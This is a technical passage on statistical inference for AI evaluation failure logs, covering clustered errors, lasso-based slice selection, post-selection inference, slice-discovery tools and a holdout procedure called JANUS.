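Whole-cluster folds can remove much of a small slice's data. If a cell has only two prompts, leaving one out removes half of its data. Spreading each slice's prompts evenly across the folds helps, except when a slice has only one prompt.

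### Mixed models with a sparse penalty

Another approach is to model the correlation directly. A mixed model adds a random intercept $u_g$ for each prompt $g$ to the log-odds in the varying-coefficient model. The intercepts come from a $\text{Normal}(0,\tau^2)$ distribution and allow some prompts to be harder than others for reasons unrelated to the slices. The R package glmmLasso fits logistic models of this kind with a lasso penalty.

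Fontaine, D'Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Locally sparse varying coefficient mixed model*, take a similar approach to effects that change over time. They developed the method to find the weeks when groups of mice differ in their mouth bacteria. One penalty can remove a variable completely, another can set its effect to zero in particular periods, and a random term accounts for repeated samples from the same animal.

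Their simulations compared the method with a version that treats all samples as independent. The simulations used 100 subjects in two groups and, by default, a correlation of 0.5 within subjects. When half of the planned samples were missing, ignoring the correlation mainly made the estimated effects less accurate, especially with a weak signal. The accuracy of the selected periods fell more when each subject had many samples. Ignoring the correlation therefore harmed selection less consistently than Belloni and colleagues' results might suggest. Both versions chose $\lambda$ with an information criterion, so the comparison does not test the effect of badly divided folds.

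The method's main limitation for failure logs is its squared-error loss, which does not suit 0/1 outcomes. The user must also assume a form for the correlation, although the method still did better than the version that assumes independence in a test where the assumed form was wrong. Its confidence bands require thousands of bootstrap samples.

Mandujano Reyes found that when clustering is weak, a logistic mixed model fitted to binary data can estimate the variance of the random intercepts as zero. The software then returns an ordinary regression with no adjustment for clustering, so evaluators should check the estimated $\tau^2$. Unlike the coefficients of an ordinary regression, those of a mixed model describe the log-odds for a given prompt, not for the slice as a whole. If the random intercepts have a standard deviation of 2, the bad cell's $\theta_{7,3}$ is about 2.1 instead of 1.37,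 although its failure rate is still 30%. To report failure rates, the evaluator has to average the predicted probabilities over the distribution of $u_g$.

### Normal approximations in small clustered evaluations

An interval can be wrong even when its standard error is correct, because the failure rate of a small clustered slice is far from normally distributed. Bowyer and colleagues (2025) showed this by simulating evaluations in which each task has its own success probability. In small evaluations, both the ordinary normal intervals and those using Miller's clustered standard error contained the true rate too rarely. Only a Bayesian model with the same cluster structure had the right coverage at every size. The test was demanding, since the average correlation within a task was about 0.6, and it favoured the Bayesian model, whose priors matched the way the data were generated. With mismatched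 priors, the Bayesian intervals were generally still at least as reliable as the normal ones.

In the running example, suppose each prompt's failure probability likewise comes from a beta distribution, with a mean of 10% and a within-prompt correlation of 0.5. About 79% of prompts then have no failures in five responses, and 2.4% fail all five times. The table describes an ordinary cell with ten prompts.

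| Outcome in an ordinary cell | Independent responses | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 0.5% | 9% |
| Failure rate of 30% or more | 0.007% | 1.5% |

In an evaluation with 96 cells, eight or nine ordinary cells would have no failures, which causes the problems with zero variance and separation described earlier. One or two would have failure rates as high as the faulty cell's. Under a normal distribution with the correct standard error, the chance of such a high rate would be only about 0.3% per cell.

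The Wilson interval also assumes independent items, as Chandrahas (2026) notes in *evalci*, a Python library for comparing evaluation results. A quick fix is to use the effective sample size in the formula. For a cell with 5 failures in 52 items, this widens the interval from 4–21% to about 2–31%, so the data can't rule out a failure rate as high as the bad cell's. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls this kind of substitution a first-order heuristic.

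### Slices with few clusters

The library *evalci* also offers a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters and recomputes the failure rate each time. Both the bootstrap and the clustered standard error estimate the variation between clusters from the data, so they become unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly reject the null hypothesis 8% to 12% of the time.

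In the running example, a user group has 125 prompts and a prompt type has about 83, which is enough for Miller's formula, but a cell has only ten. With equal clusters, the formula's estimate averages 90% of the true variance for ten prompts and 50% for two. For a single prompt, the estimate is exactly zero, because the deviations from the slice's own average add up to zero.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) discusses two standard corrections, CR2 and the wild cluster bootstrap, which help but still depend on the clusters in the sample. If a slice has only one source, no method can estimate the variation between sources from that slice, so the paper takes this variation from earlier evaluations. An evaluator with 1,000 prompts can do something similar within one evaluation by estimating $\rho$ from all the prompts and applying the resulting design effect to every cell.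 This assumes that the correlation is about the same in every cell, which may not be true of a faulty one.

A single source also makes the finding ambiguous. If all the questions of one type are about the same passage, a high failure rate could come from the type or from the passage, and telling the two apart requires questions about other passages.

A judge model that grades every item creates a similar problem. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed 141 responses from the AILuminate safety benchmark, each graded by three judge models. Differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements about particular items for another 17%. Adding items does not reduce the error from the choice of judge, so ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the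 number of items grew. A judge that is equally strict everywhere has little effect on the gaps between slices, but one that is too strict only on prompt type 7 creates a false gap that is the same in every fold and every bootstrap sample. Grading some of those items with a different judge, or by hand, can expose the error.

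## Confidence in a slice the lasso has selected

Suppose an evaluator fixes the candidate library, all 96 cells of the running example, before looking at any failures, and the lasso then gives user group 3 with prompt type 7 a nonzero coefficient. This proves only that the slice's covariance with failure exceeded the penalty in this sample. A real fault can produce such a covariance, but so can chance, and with 96 slices it is more likely that at least one will be selected by chance.

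### The largest of 96 chance gaps

If all 96 cells had a true failure rate of 10%, the highest observed rate would be about 2.5 standard errors above that on average, because the largest of 96 independent standard normal draws averages about 2.5. If items are independent, a cell's standard error is 4.2 points, so the highest observed rate should be near 20%. With the clustered standard error of 7.2 points, it should be near 28%, close to the 30% of the one truly failing cell.

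These figures use a normal approximation, which is too optimistic for clustered items. It gives a 23% chance that at least one of the 96 ordinary cells reaches 30%. With the beta-distributed prompt difficulty used earlier, about 1.5% of ordinary cells reach 30%, and the chance that at least one does is about 77%.

The failing cell may not even rank first. Its outcomes vary more than those of ordinary cells, which raises its clustered standard error to about 11 points. It therefore ranks above all 95 others only slightly more than half the time, compared with over 90% if items are independent.

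### Why a penalty tuned for prediction admits false slices

Cross-validation is good at choosing a lasso penalty for prediction. Chetverikov, Liao and Chernozhukov (2016), in *On Cross-Validated Lasso*, prove that the resulting prediction error shrinks nearly as fast as possible as data accumulate. But *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* shows, for a simple example, that the penalty with the best predictions selects the wrong variables with a probability that approaches 1. A larger penalty can select the right variables.

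The running example shows why. Here the items are independent, each cell has one column, and there is one real gap, of 20 points. The table compares three values of the lasso's threshold.

| Threshold | False cells expected | Typical estimate of the real gap | Root mean squared error over all cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 points | 30 | 16 points | 1.7 points |
| 8.0 points | 5 | 12 points | 1.0 points |
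| 12.5 points | 0.3 | 8 points | 1.3 points |

The 8-point threshold has the lowest error, but about five of the six cells it selects are false. Roughly half of the false ones look unusually good and half unusually bad. A higher threshold would remove them, but each extra point also shrinks the estimate of the real gap by a point, which adds more error than a few small false coefficients do.

Shrinkage causes a second problem when columns are correlated, even if only by chance. Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015), in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, simulated 1,010 observations with 1,000 independent predictors, 200 of which had strong effects. Ordinary least squares ranked all 200 above the rest. Over 100 runs, the lasso selected an average of 32 real predictors before its first false one, and by the time it had selected all 200, 15% of its selections were false. The lasso shrinks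 the real effects, so part of each one stays in the residual, and irrelevant columns that correlate with the residual by chance can then be selected.

Su and colleagues prove that no choice of $\lambda$ avoids this trade-off when a fixed share of the predictors matters. Their theorem does not cover one bad cell among 96 disjoint ones, but shrinkage causes the same problem when slices overlap. If the lasso shrinks the bad cell's gap from 20 points to 10, about five excess failures stay in the residual, and they also count towards the overlapping slices for user group 3 and prompt type 7.

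An evaluator who wants to select slices can instead set $\lambda$ based on the size of the noise. The Stata package *lassopack* (2019) offers this kind of penalty as well as cross-validation, and the clustered weights of Belloni and colleagues follow the same principle.

### Overlapping slices that trade places

*Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2013) points out that the lasso tends to pick one variable from a correlated set. A small change in the data can change which one it picks. Suppose the library also contains a slice that shares 42 of the bad cell's 52 items and has 10 ordinary items of its own. The choice between the two slices depends on the 20 items they do not share. The bad cell's 10 should contain about three failures and the other slice's 10 about one. But each set of 10 comes from only two prompts, so one hard prompt can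 give the other slice more failures than the bad cell.

The evaluator would then report a real fault under the wrong name. The elastic net adds a penalty on the squared coefficients to the lasso, which makes it more likely to keep both slices. When it keeps both, the evaluator knows that the data do not clearly separate them.

### Ordinary p-values after selection

Refitting a regression with only the selected slices gives p-values that are too small, because the lasso selected those slices for having large gaps in the same data. When none of the 96 cells truly differs from the rest, the largest gap is typically 2.5 standard errors. A gap of that size has a one-sided p-value of 0.006 for a single cell, but the chance that at least one of the 96 cells has a gap that large is 46%.

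The problem also appears in small regressions. D'Alessandro and Thoresen (2025), in *Methods of Selective Inference for Linear Mixed Models*, simulated 40 clusters of five observations with six predictors, three of them irrelevant. They aimed for a 5% chance of any false finding and corrected for the number of tests. When they ignored the selection step, the chance was 11%, and the nominal 95% intervals for irrelevant predictors contained zero only 85% of the time.

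### Splitting the prompts

The simplest remedy is to select slices on one part of the data and test them on another.

1. Divide the prompts in each cell at random into two halves, keeping all five responses to a prompt together.
2. Use the first half to choose $\lambda$ and select slices.
3. Refit an unpenalised regression with the selected slices on the second half, using clustered standard errors, and correct for the number of slices tested.

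The second half of the data was not used for selection, so ordinary tests on it are valid. Splitting works with any selection method, including a logistic pliable lasso with a cross-validated $\lambda$. Refitting also removes the shrinkage. The only essential assumption is that the two halves are independent, which is why D'Alessandro and Thoresen insist on splitting whole clusters.

Splitting greatly reduces power for small slices. Each half contains about five prompts from the bad cell, and the clustered standard error rises from 7.2 to 10.2 points, so the 20-point gap is just under two standard errors. If selection and confirmation each require about two, the cell passes both stages only about a quarter of the time, even without a correction for multiple tests. With five prompts, the evaluator should also estimate the within-prompt correlation from the whole evaluation, as described earlier.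 In the simulation with 40 clusters, splitting detected 89% of the real effects, compared with nearly 100% for the invalid tests. With 20 clusters, it detected 60%, compared with 93%.

The result also depends on the split. An evaluator who redraws the split until a favoured slice passes is using the second half for selection too, so it is best to fix the random seed in advance.

### Exact selective inference

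Lee and colleagues use all the data for both steps and correct the p-value for the selection. For numerical outcomes and a fixed $\lambda$, their method works as follows.

1. Fit the lasso and record which slices it selects and the sign of each coefficient.
2. Describe all the outcome vectors $y$ that would have given the same slices and signs. For the lasso these satisfy a set of linear inequalities, $Ay\le b$.
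3. Write the refitted coefficient of one slice as a weighted sum of the outcomes, $\eta^Ty$, and hold fixed the part of the data that is independent of it. The inequalities then confine $\eta^Ty$ to a range from $V^-$ to $V^+$.
4. Compare the observed coefficient with a normal distribution cut off at those two limits.

In the simplest case, with disjoint cells and a threshold of $t$ standard errors, the one-sided p-value of a selected gap of $z$ standard errors becomes

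$$p=\frac{\Phi(-z)}{\Phi(-t)}$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The denominator is the chance that an ordinary cell passes the threshold on the same side. The table uses $t=2$.

| Observed gap | Standard error | Ordinary p-value | Selective p-value | Selective 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.7 points | 4.2 points | 0.02 | 0.79 | −146 to 13 points |
| 10.4 points | 4.2 points | 0.006 | 0.28 | −21 to 18 points |
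| 20 points | 4.2 points | Below 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 | 11 to 28 points |
| 20 points | 7.2 points | 0.003 | 0.12 | −15 to 34 points |

The confidence interval for a gap far above the threshold is almost the same as the ordinary one. The interval for a gap just above the threshold is extremely wide, because an observation that close is consistent with many true values, including impossible ones. Lee and colleagues describe the same pattern. In their diabetes data, the lasso selected four variables, one of which looked significant in an ordinary refit but not after correcting for selection.

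Among datasets in which the lasso selects this same set of slices, 95% of the intervals contain the true coefficient. That coefficient is the slice's gap after adjusting for the other selected slices, so it changes if the set changes. The p-values correct only for selection. If the lasso selects five ordinary cells, there is a 23% chance that at least one has a selective p-value below 0.05, so the evaluator needs a further correction for the number selected.

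The method assumes independent normal errors with a variance that is known or well estimated. *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures* (Tibshirani, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) extends the method to every step of the lasso path under similar assumptions and provides the R package selectiveInference. For logistic loss, *A parametric distribution for exact post-selection inference with data carving* (2023) cites an extension by Taylor and Tibshirani to penalised likelihood models.

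The pliable lasso's norms give its selection regions curved boundaries, so linear inequalities no longer describe them. *Selective Inference for Additive and Linear Mixed Models* (2020) avoids needing a formula for the region by simulating new values of the coefficient, rebuilding the outcomes, rerunning the selection and keeping the draws that give the same selection. The method works with clustered data and any selection rule that depends deterministically on the outcomes, so it could in principle cover a pliable lasso for numerical outcomes.

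But it works poorly when the selection is unstable. In D'Alessandro and Thoresen's simulation with 25 predictors, only 13% of the draws reproduced the lasso's selection, compared with 93% for stepwise selection. The lasso version found almost none of the real effects once there were more than 50 predictors. In a real cholesterol dataset with 200 noise variables added, the lasso version found the effect of age more often than splitting did (95% of runs against 72%), but its intervals were two and a half times as wide. D'Alessandro and Thoresen conclude that splitting by cluster is the most reliable option when there are many variables.

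### The debiased lasso

The debiased or desparsified lasso tries to remove the shrinkage, and it gives an interval for every slice in the library, whether or not the lasso selected it. After an ordinary lasso fit, it regresses each column $x_j$ on all the others with a second lasso. The residual $z_j$ is the part of the slice that the other slices do not explain. The method then adds back the effect that the first fit missed:

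$$\hat b_j=\hat\beta_j+\frac{z_j^T(y-X\hat\beta)}{z_j^Tx_j}$$

In large samples, $\hat b_j$ is approximately normal around the true coefficient, so an ordinary confidence interval works. Liu, Xu and Li (2017) list the method's drawbacks in *A Bootstrap Lasso + Partial Ridge Method to Construct Confidence Intervals*. It assumes that a sparse linear model is correct, solves a separate optimisation problem for each column, and needs $s\log p/\sqrt N$ to be small, where $s$ of the $p$ slices have real effects. This quantity is 0.06 for one bad cell among 96. For ten among 480, it is 0.9, or 1.5 with the effective sample size of 1,667, so the normal approximation could be poor.

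For disjoint cells, the debiased estimate is essentially the raw gap with its usual standard error. Debiasing is therefore no better than a table of rates for small slices, and it needs the same correction for 96 tests, which requires a gap of about 3.5 standard errors. It is more useful when slices overlap. A 2014 version by van de Geer and colleagues covers logistic loss, but D'Alessandro and Thoresen's comparison for clustered data does not include a debiased method.

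### Lasso plus partial ridge

Liu and colleagues begin with a problem in an older method, which selects variables with the lasso, refits by least squares and bootstraps both steps. The lasso drops small but real effects from most of the bootstrap fits, so the confidence intervals for those effects can shrink to the single point zero. Nominal 95% intervals for such effects often contained the true value less than half the time.

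Their replacement has four steps.

1. Select slices with the lasso.
2. Refit all the slices, with no penalty on the selected ones and a small penalty, $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_j\beta_j^2$, on the rest.
3. Take the residuals from a least-squares refit of the selected slices, resample them, and add them to that refit's predictions to make new outcomes.
4. Repeat the selection and partial ridge fit on many such datasets, and compute each interval from the spread of the estimates.

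Unselected slices now get intervals of positive width. In the simulations, coverage for small nonzero effects was about 50% higher than with the older method, and the intervals were 35% shorter on average than those of the debiased lasso. However, the theory assumes that the errors are independent with equal variance and that every effect is either much larger or much smaller than $1/\sqrt N$. The proof that the intervals are valid also requires uncorrelated columns.

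Liu and colleagues report poor results when the signal-to-noise ratio is 1 or less. In the running example, the ratio is 0.24 for cell averages and 0.005 for single items. Resampling residuals from single items also turns 0/1 outcomes into values such as 1.2 and separates residuals that came from the same prompt. Herlihy and colleagues avoid the first of these two problems by applying the method to slice averages. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that resamples rows instead of residuals. An evaluator could adapt it to resample whole prompts, but Liu and colleagues have no proof for this version even when the rows are independent.

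### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, propose keeping only the variables that the lasso selects again and again. The evaluator draws many random halves of the data, runs the selection on each, and keeps the slices whose selection frequency exceeds a cutoff $\pi$. If the lasso selects $q$ of the $p$ slices on average, then, as *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features* (2021) gives the bound, the expected number of false selections is at most

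$$\frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

With 96 cells, an average of five selections and a cutoff of 0.9, this is 0.33. At a cutoff of 0.6 it is 1.3.

The bound assumes that the selection does better than random guessing and that all irrelevant slices are equally likely to enter. The second assumption fails if slices differ in size and the column scaling makes large or small ones more likely to enter. *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) notes that Shah and Samworth's version needs neither assumption. That version draws the halves in complementary pairs, as *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) describes.

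All responses to a prompt must go in the same half. If the evaluator splits the data by individual response, 97% of prompts have at least one response in each half, so a few hard prompts make an ordinary cell look stable.

Suppose the bad cell has an observed gap of 20 points and the lasso selects about five cells per half. With independent items, the bad cell enters in about 98% of the halves. With correlated responses, it enters in about 51%, which is below even the 0.6 cutoff. When no cell differs from the rest, the cell with the largest chance gap typically enters in about 40%, which is hard to distinguish from 51%. A frequency of 51% also doesn't mean a 51% probability of a real fault, since only a posterior inclusion probability can be interpreted that way. If two overlapping slices each enter in half of the samples, both miss the cutoff.

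Stability selection works with any selection method, including the pliable lasso and logistic loss.

### Knockoffs

Barber and Candès introduced knockoffs in 2015 to limit the expected share of false selections. The analyst builds a fake copy of every column that has the same correlations with the other columns but no link of its own to the outcome. A lasso then fits the real and fake columns together. For each slice, $W_j$ is the absolute coefficient of the real column minus that of its copy. An irrelevant slice is equally likely to lose to its copy or beat it, so the number of large negative values estimates the number of large positive values that are false. To keep the expected false share below $r$, the method finds the smallest cutoff $T$ with

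$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le-T\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge T\}}\le r$$

and selects the slices with $W_j\ge T$.

The 1 in the numerator makes the method unsuitable for isolated faults. At $r=10\%$, the inequality can hold only if at least ten slices pass the cutoff. If the library has only one bad cell, the method would therefore nearly always select nothing, however severe the fault. Knockoffs suit a library where dozens of slices might really differ.

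A 2018 version of knockoffs covers logistic and other outcomes if the analyst knows the joint distribution of the features. D'Alessandro and Thoresen write that knockoffs typically assume independent observations, so they are unsuitable for clustered data without modification.

### Which methods fit a clustered failure log

| Method | Logistic loss | Overlapping group penalties | Clustered data |
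|---|---|---|---|
| Sample splitting | Yes | Yes | Yes, by splitting whole clusters |
| Exact selective inference | Extension for large samples | Only by simulation, in principle | By simulation, for numerical outcomes |
| Debiased lasso | Yes | Designed for the plain lasso | Not in D'Alessandro and Thoresen's comparison |
| Lasso plus partial ridge | Linear models only | Designed for the plain lasso | Resampling clusters is untested |
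| Stability selection | Yes | Yes | By subsampling whole clusters |
| Knockoffs | Yes, with known feature distribution | In principle | Standard versions assume independence |

Tibshirani and Friedman provide no tests or intervals for the modifying effects that the pliable lasso selects. For a logistic pliable lasso on clustered items, sample splitting is the only method in the table that gives both a valid test and an interval without new theory.

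### When the lasso recovers the right slices

The lasso provably selects exactly the right set as data accumulate if the errors are independent, $\lambda$ is suitable, the effects are large enough, and correlation between the relevant and irrelevant columns is limited.

The results that Su and colleagues cite need every real effect to be at least a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{2\log p}$ when all columns have unit length. For a slice, this means

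$$|\text{gap}|\;\ge\;c\,\sqrt{2\log p}\;\times\;\text{SE of the gap}$$

where $c$ is an unspecified constant. The table sets $c=1$, which is optimistic, since a gap of exactly this size would pass a threshold at the same level only half the time.

| Slices in the library | Items per slice | Smallest gap, independent items | Smallest gap, design effect of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 625 | 2.4 points | 4.2 points |
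| 96 | 52 | 13 points | 22 points |
| 480 | 10 | 33 points | 57 points |

The 20-point gap meets the requirement if items are independent, but not if responses to a prompt are correlated. For a ten-item slice in the largest library to meet the requirement, the model would have to fail on it about two thirds of the time. Finer slices are harder to recover mostly because each has fewer items, and partly because the library grows.

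The second requirement is the irrepresentable condition. Number the relevant columns first, and let $C_{11}$ contain their correlations with each other and $C_{21}$ the correlations of the irrelevant columns with them. In the form Liu and colleagues give, every entry of

$$\big|C_{21}C_{11}^{-1}\,\text{sign}(\beta_S)\big|$$

must be below 1, where $\beta_S$ contains the real effects. In words, the evaluator regresses an irrelevant column on the relevant ones, adds up the coefficients with the signs of the real effects, and checks that the total lies between −1 and 1.

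A library that contains both cells and whole user groups can easily violate this. Suppose the system fails more often for user group 3 on some of the twelve prompt types but is normal on the others. With standardised columns and cells of equal size, the total for the whole-group column is 0.83 if three prompt types are faulty and 1.12 if four are. With four, a $\lambda$ large enough to keep out chance gaps also tends to let in user group 3 as a whole, although eight of its twelve cells are normal, and more data do not correct this.

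### Why a zero coefficient does not mean a slice is safe

A threshold strict enough to exclude chance gaps also excludes many real ones. For example, at the threshold for 96 cells in the last table, a cell with a true failure rate of 20%, twice the average, gets a zero coefficient about 73% of the time if items are independent and about 95% of the time if responses are correlated. A coefficient can also be zero because the lasso has attributed the excess failures to an overlapping slice, or because the cell contains too few prompts to pass the threshold under any plausible fault.

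An evaluator who wants to call a slice safe needs an upper limit on its gap. If the observed gap is zero, ruling out a gap of 5 points or more with a one-sided 95% limit requires a standard error of about 3 points. At a 10% failure rate, this takes about 97 independent items, or 58 prompts with five correlated responses each, while the cells in the running example have about ten.

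## Slices proposed after seeing the errors

The thresholds for 96 cells are valid only because the evaluator listed the cells before looking at any failures. People often read the failures first. An evaluator might notice that several failed prompts mention a deadline, then check whether prompts with deadlines fail more often than others. Prompts with deadlines probably will fail more often in the same log, because the evaluator got the idea from that log's failures.

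### How many slices could the evaluator have reported?

A correction for multiple tests depends on the size of the candidate library, but an evaluator who starts from the failures knows only how many slices ended up on the list. Suppose the list contains the worst five of the 96 cells, and the evaluator corrects for five tests, which lowers a one-sided 5% level to 1% per slice. Even if no cell differs from the rest, there is a 62% chance that at least one of the 96 appears significant at that level.

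The true number of candidates can be much larger than 96. If a slice may combine any of the recorded features, and feature $j$ has $d_j$ values, there are

$$\prod_j (1+d_j) - 1$$

possible slices, because each slice either requires one of the values or ignores the feature. Eight user groups, twelve prompt types and five languages give 701 slices. Ten more yes/no features raise the number to 41 million, although most of those slices would be empty or nearly identical to others. For slices that someone describes freely in words, there is no number to correct for.

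To deal with this, an evaluator can declare a family of slices large enough to include anything the search could return, and accept the wider intervals this requires. Alternatively, the evaluator can test the proposed slices on items that were not used to propose them.

### Searching combinations of recorded features

Some tools search the recorded features directly. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) describes Slice Finder, which either fits a decision tree or works through combinations of features. The paper warns that some slices will look bad by chance. *HiBug2* (2025) lists combinations of attributes and keeps those with at least a minimum number of items.

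The most thorough search comes from Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*. Their program is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring slices, and it skips any combination that provably can't be among them. For a slice with $n_S$ of the $N$ items and failure rate $r_S$, against an overall rate $r$, the score is

$$\alpha\Big(\frac{r_S}{r}-1\Big)-(1-\alpha)\Big(\frac{N}{n_S}-1\Big)$$

The first part of the score increases with the failure rate, and the second lowers the score of small slices. A slice must also contain at least 32 items or 1% of the data, whichever is more. In the running example the minimum is 50 items, so the bad cell only just qualifies. At $\alpha=0.95$, the value used in most of the experiments, its score is $0.95\times2-0.05\times95$, or about −2.9, so SliceLine doesn't report it, because it reports only slices with positive scores. At $\alpha=0.99$ the bad cell scores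 about 1, but so does any cell of that size with a failure rate near 30%, and every cell with a rate above roughly 20% has a positive score. By a normal approximation, about one ordinary cell would exceed 20% by chance if items were independent, and about nine would with the correlated responses assumed earlier.

Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that false discoveries are unlikely because the program returns only a few large slices, which people then inspect. This is reasonable for their census data, which have 2.5 million rows. The search evaluated about 39,000 combinations of two or three features, but each slice had at least 24,583 rows. At a 10% error rate, the largest gap expected by chance among 39,000 such slices would be under one percentage point. In a log of 5,000 items, the error rates of the smallest slices the program allows have a standard error of more than four points.

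### Clusters and written descriptions

Recorded features may not include the property that matters. Other tools therefore start from embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes for each item, in which similar items lie close together. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, look for a region of this space where the model's average loss is high. If item $i$ has embedding $x_i$ and loss $\ell_i$, they choose a centre $\mu$ and a precision $\tau$ to maximise

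$$\frac{\sum_i k_i\ell_i}{\sum_i k_i},\qquad k_i=\max\big(1-\tau\|x_i-\mu\|^2,\,0\big)$$

while keeping the total weight $\sum_i k_i$ above a minimum, usually 2% or 5% of the dataset. On a model that classifies product reviews, the first region contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently marked as negative. It had learned the task only from English sentences. The search always returns the worst region it can find, whether or not the failures are concentrated anywhere.

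*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) fits a mixture model that clusters items by their embeddings, true labels and predicted labels, then picks the phrase that best matches each cluster. On 1,235 test problems with a known failing slice, it found the slice 36% of the time. Because every problem had a failing slice, the test doesn't measure how often the method reports one when there is none.

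The clusters also include many items from outside the real slice. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) looked at the ten items that each tool ranked highest in its slice. Depending on the type of fault, 29% to 43% of Spotlight's items belonged to the real slice, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino and 47% to 61% for their own method. If half of a discovered slice comes from a real slice with a 20-point gap and the rest is ordinary, the discovered slice has a gap of about 10 points.

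*BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares how well two language models predict each word in a collection of texts. It combines the word's embedding with the probabilities that the two models gave it, and trains a sparse autoencoder on the result, which is a network that describes each word with a few of 3,000 learned features. It keeps the features whose top words show a large difference in performance between the models, and uses a third language model to describe what those words have in common. All three steps use the same 80 million words, so the differences in performance help to create, select and label the features.

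A slice is easiest to apply to new data when it has a written description. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to label each item by a user-written criterion, which turns a phrase such as "mentions a deadline" into a 0/1 column. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) clusters only the misclassified items. Every item in such a cluster is a failure, so a regression can't use the cluster until a rule also determines which successes belong to it.

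| Tool | What a regression receives | What the search has already used |
|---|---|---|
| SliceLine | A rule on recorded features | The errors of all items searched |
| Spotlight | A region of embedding space | The losses of all items searched |
| Domino | Cluster memberships and a phrase | True and predicted labels |
| CB-SLICE | Clusters of failures with keywords | The errors, and no successes |
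| BehaviorBox | Groups of words with a description | Both models' probabilities |
| Written criterion | A 0/1 column for any dataset | Whatever failures its author had read |

### Slices whose definition includes the outcome

Testing a proposed slice on new items corrects for the search that found it, but doesn't help if membership in the slice depends on how the system responded. Domino's mixture model uses the predicted label, so the prediction can affect which cluster an item is assigned to.

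Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, show how much this can matter. They used validation images to fit a version of Domino that ignores the true labels, then assigned separate test images to the clusters. One cluster of skin lesions had 17 malignant and 721 benign cases, and the classifier was only 5% accurate on it. About 701 of the 738 predictions were wrong, and at least 684 of those errors were benign lesions called malignant. The clustering gave heavy weight to the classifier's predictions, so the cluster may largely consist of lesions that the classifier called malignant. Since malignant lesions are rare in these data, accuracy in such a group would be low wherever the errors came from.

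The same applies to BehaviorBox's learned features, which take the models' probabilities as input. An evaluator can instead label new items using the written description and the prompt. The person or model doing the labelling shouldn't see the response or its grade.

### How JANUS checks a list of slices

*Measurement Under Selection* introduces JANUS, a procedure for deciding which slices on a fixed list to report. It works as follows.

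1. Divide the items into a discovery set and a holdout set. Any failures that helped to suggest slices must come from a third set.
2. Compute the gap of each slice in the discovery set.
3. Make decoys. Pick a slice at random, shuffle its yes/no labels among the discovery items, and compute the gap again. The decoy has the same size as the slice but no real link to the failures.
4. Choose a threshold $t$. If $R(t)$ of the $L$ real slices and $D(t)$ of the $K$ decoys have gaps of at least $t$ in either direction, estimate the false share of the selected slices as

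$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(t)}{\max(1,R(t))}$$

   and take the smallest $t$ that keeps this at or below 10%.
5. Recompute the gaps of the selected slices in the holdout set. Report a slice if its gap has the same sign as before and is at least 10 points, with enough items on both sides.

The paper first tests this on 160 questions with a planted difficulty. In each question, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, must find a renewal code in a set of linked tables. Half the questions need one lookup to get from a project to its code, and the other half need three. The model answered 102 correctly. JANUS tested ten slices, with 80 questions in each set, and confirmed six.

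| Slice | Failure rate inside | Failure rate outside | Discovery gap | Holdout gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lookups | 65% | 7.5% | 67 points | 48 points |
| Three lookups, indirect question | 72.5% | 24% | 55 | 42 |
| Three lookups, indirect question, similar rows | 70% | 31% | 44 | 34 |
| Three lookups, similar rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | 27 | 42 |
| Three lookups, flattened tables | 57.5% | 29% | 27 | 30 |
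| Needed rows near the end | 22.5% | 50% | −25 | −30 |

The first five are one finding. Questions with three lookups and flattened tables fail 57.5% of the time, but the rates above imply that those with three lookups and ordinary tables fail 72.5%. The flattened slice stands out only because the comparison group includes all the easy questions. The paper also says that a confirmed combination isn't evidence of an interaction. To find an interaction, the evaluator needs a model with main effects, such as the varying-coefficient model.

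JANUS confirmed no slices on two public benchmarks. It tested seven slices on 150 questions from MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, and 41 slices on 115 questions from LongBench v2. No slice passed even the discovery step, although SliceLine found groups with high failure rates in both benchmarks. In a separate run on LongBench v2, 20 slices had discovery gaps of at least 10 points. Only one exceeded a threshold based on decoys, and its gap shrank from −36 points in the discovery set to −5 in the holdout set.

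### Comparison with permutation tests and Benjamini–Hochberg

A permutation test answers the same question as the decoys, one slice at a time. It asks how often a random reassignment of the slice's labels would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. For 0/1 outcomes that share is available exactly, without simulation. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the $L$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $r$ for which

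$$p_{(r)}\le \frac{q\,r}{L}$$

and selects the first $r$ slices. Its aim is to keep the expected share of false selections below $q$.

At $q=10\%$, Benjamini–Hochberg selected the same six slices as JANUS in the controlled audit and none on the benchmarks. At 5% it selected two. A stricter rule, which compares each gap with the largest gap in each shuffled dataset, selected three. All of these selections also passed the holdout check.

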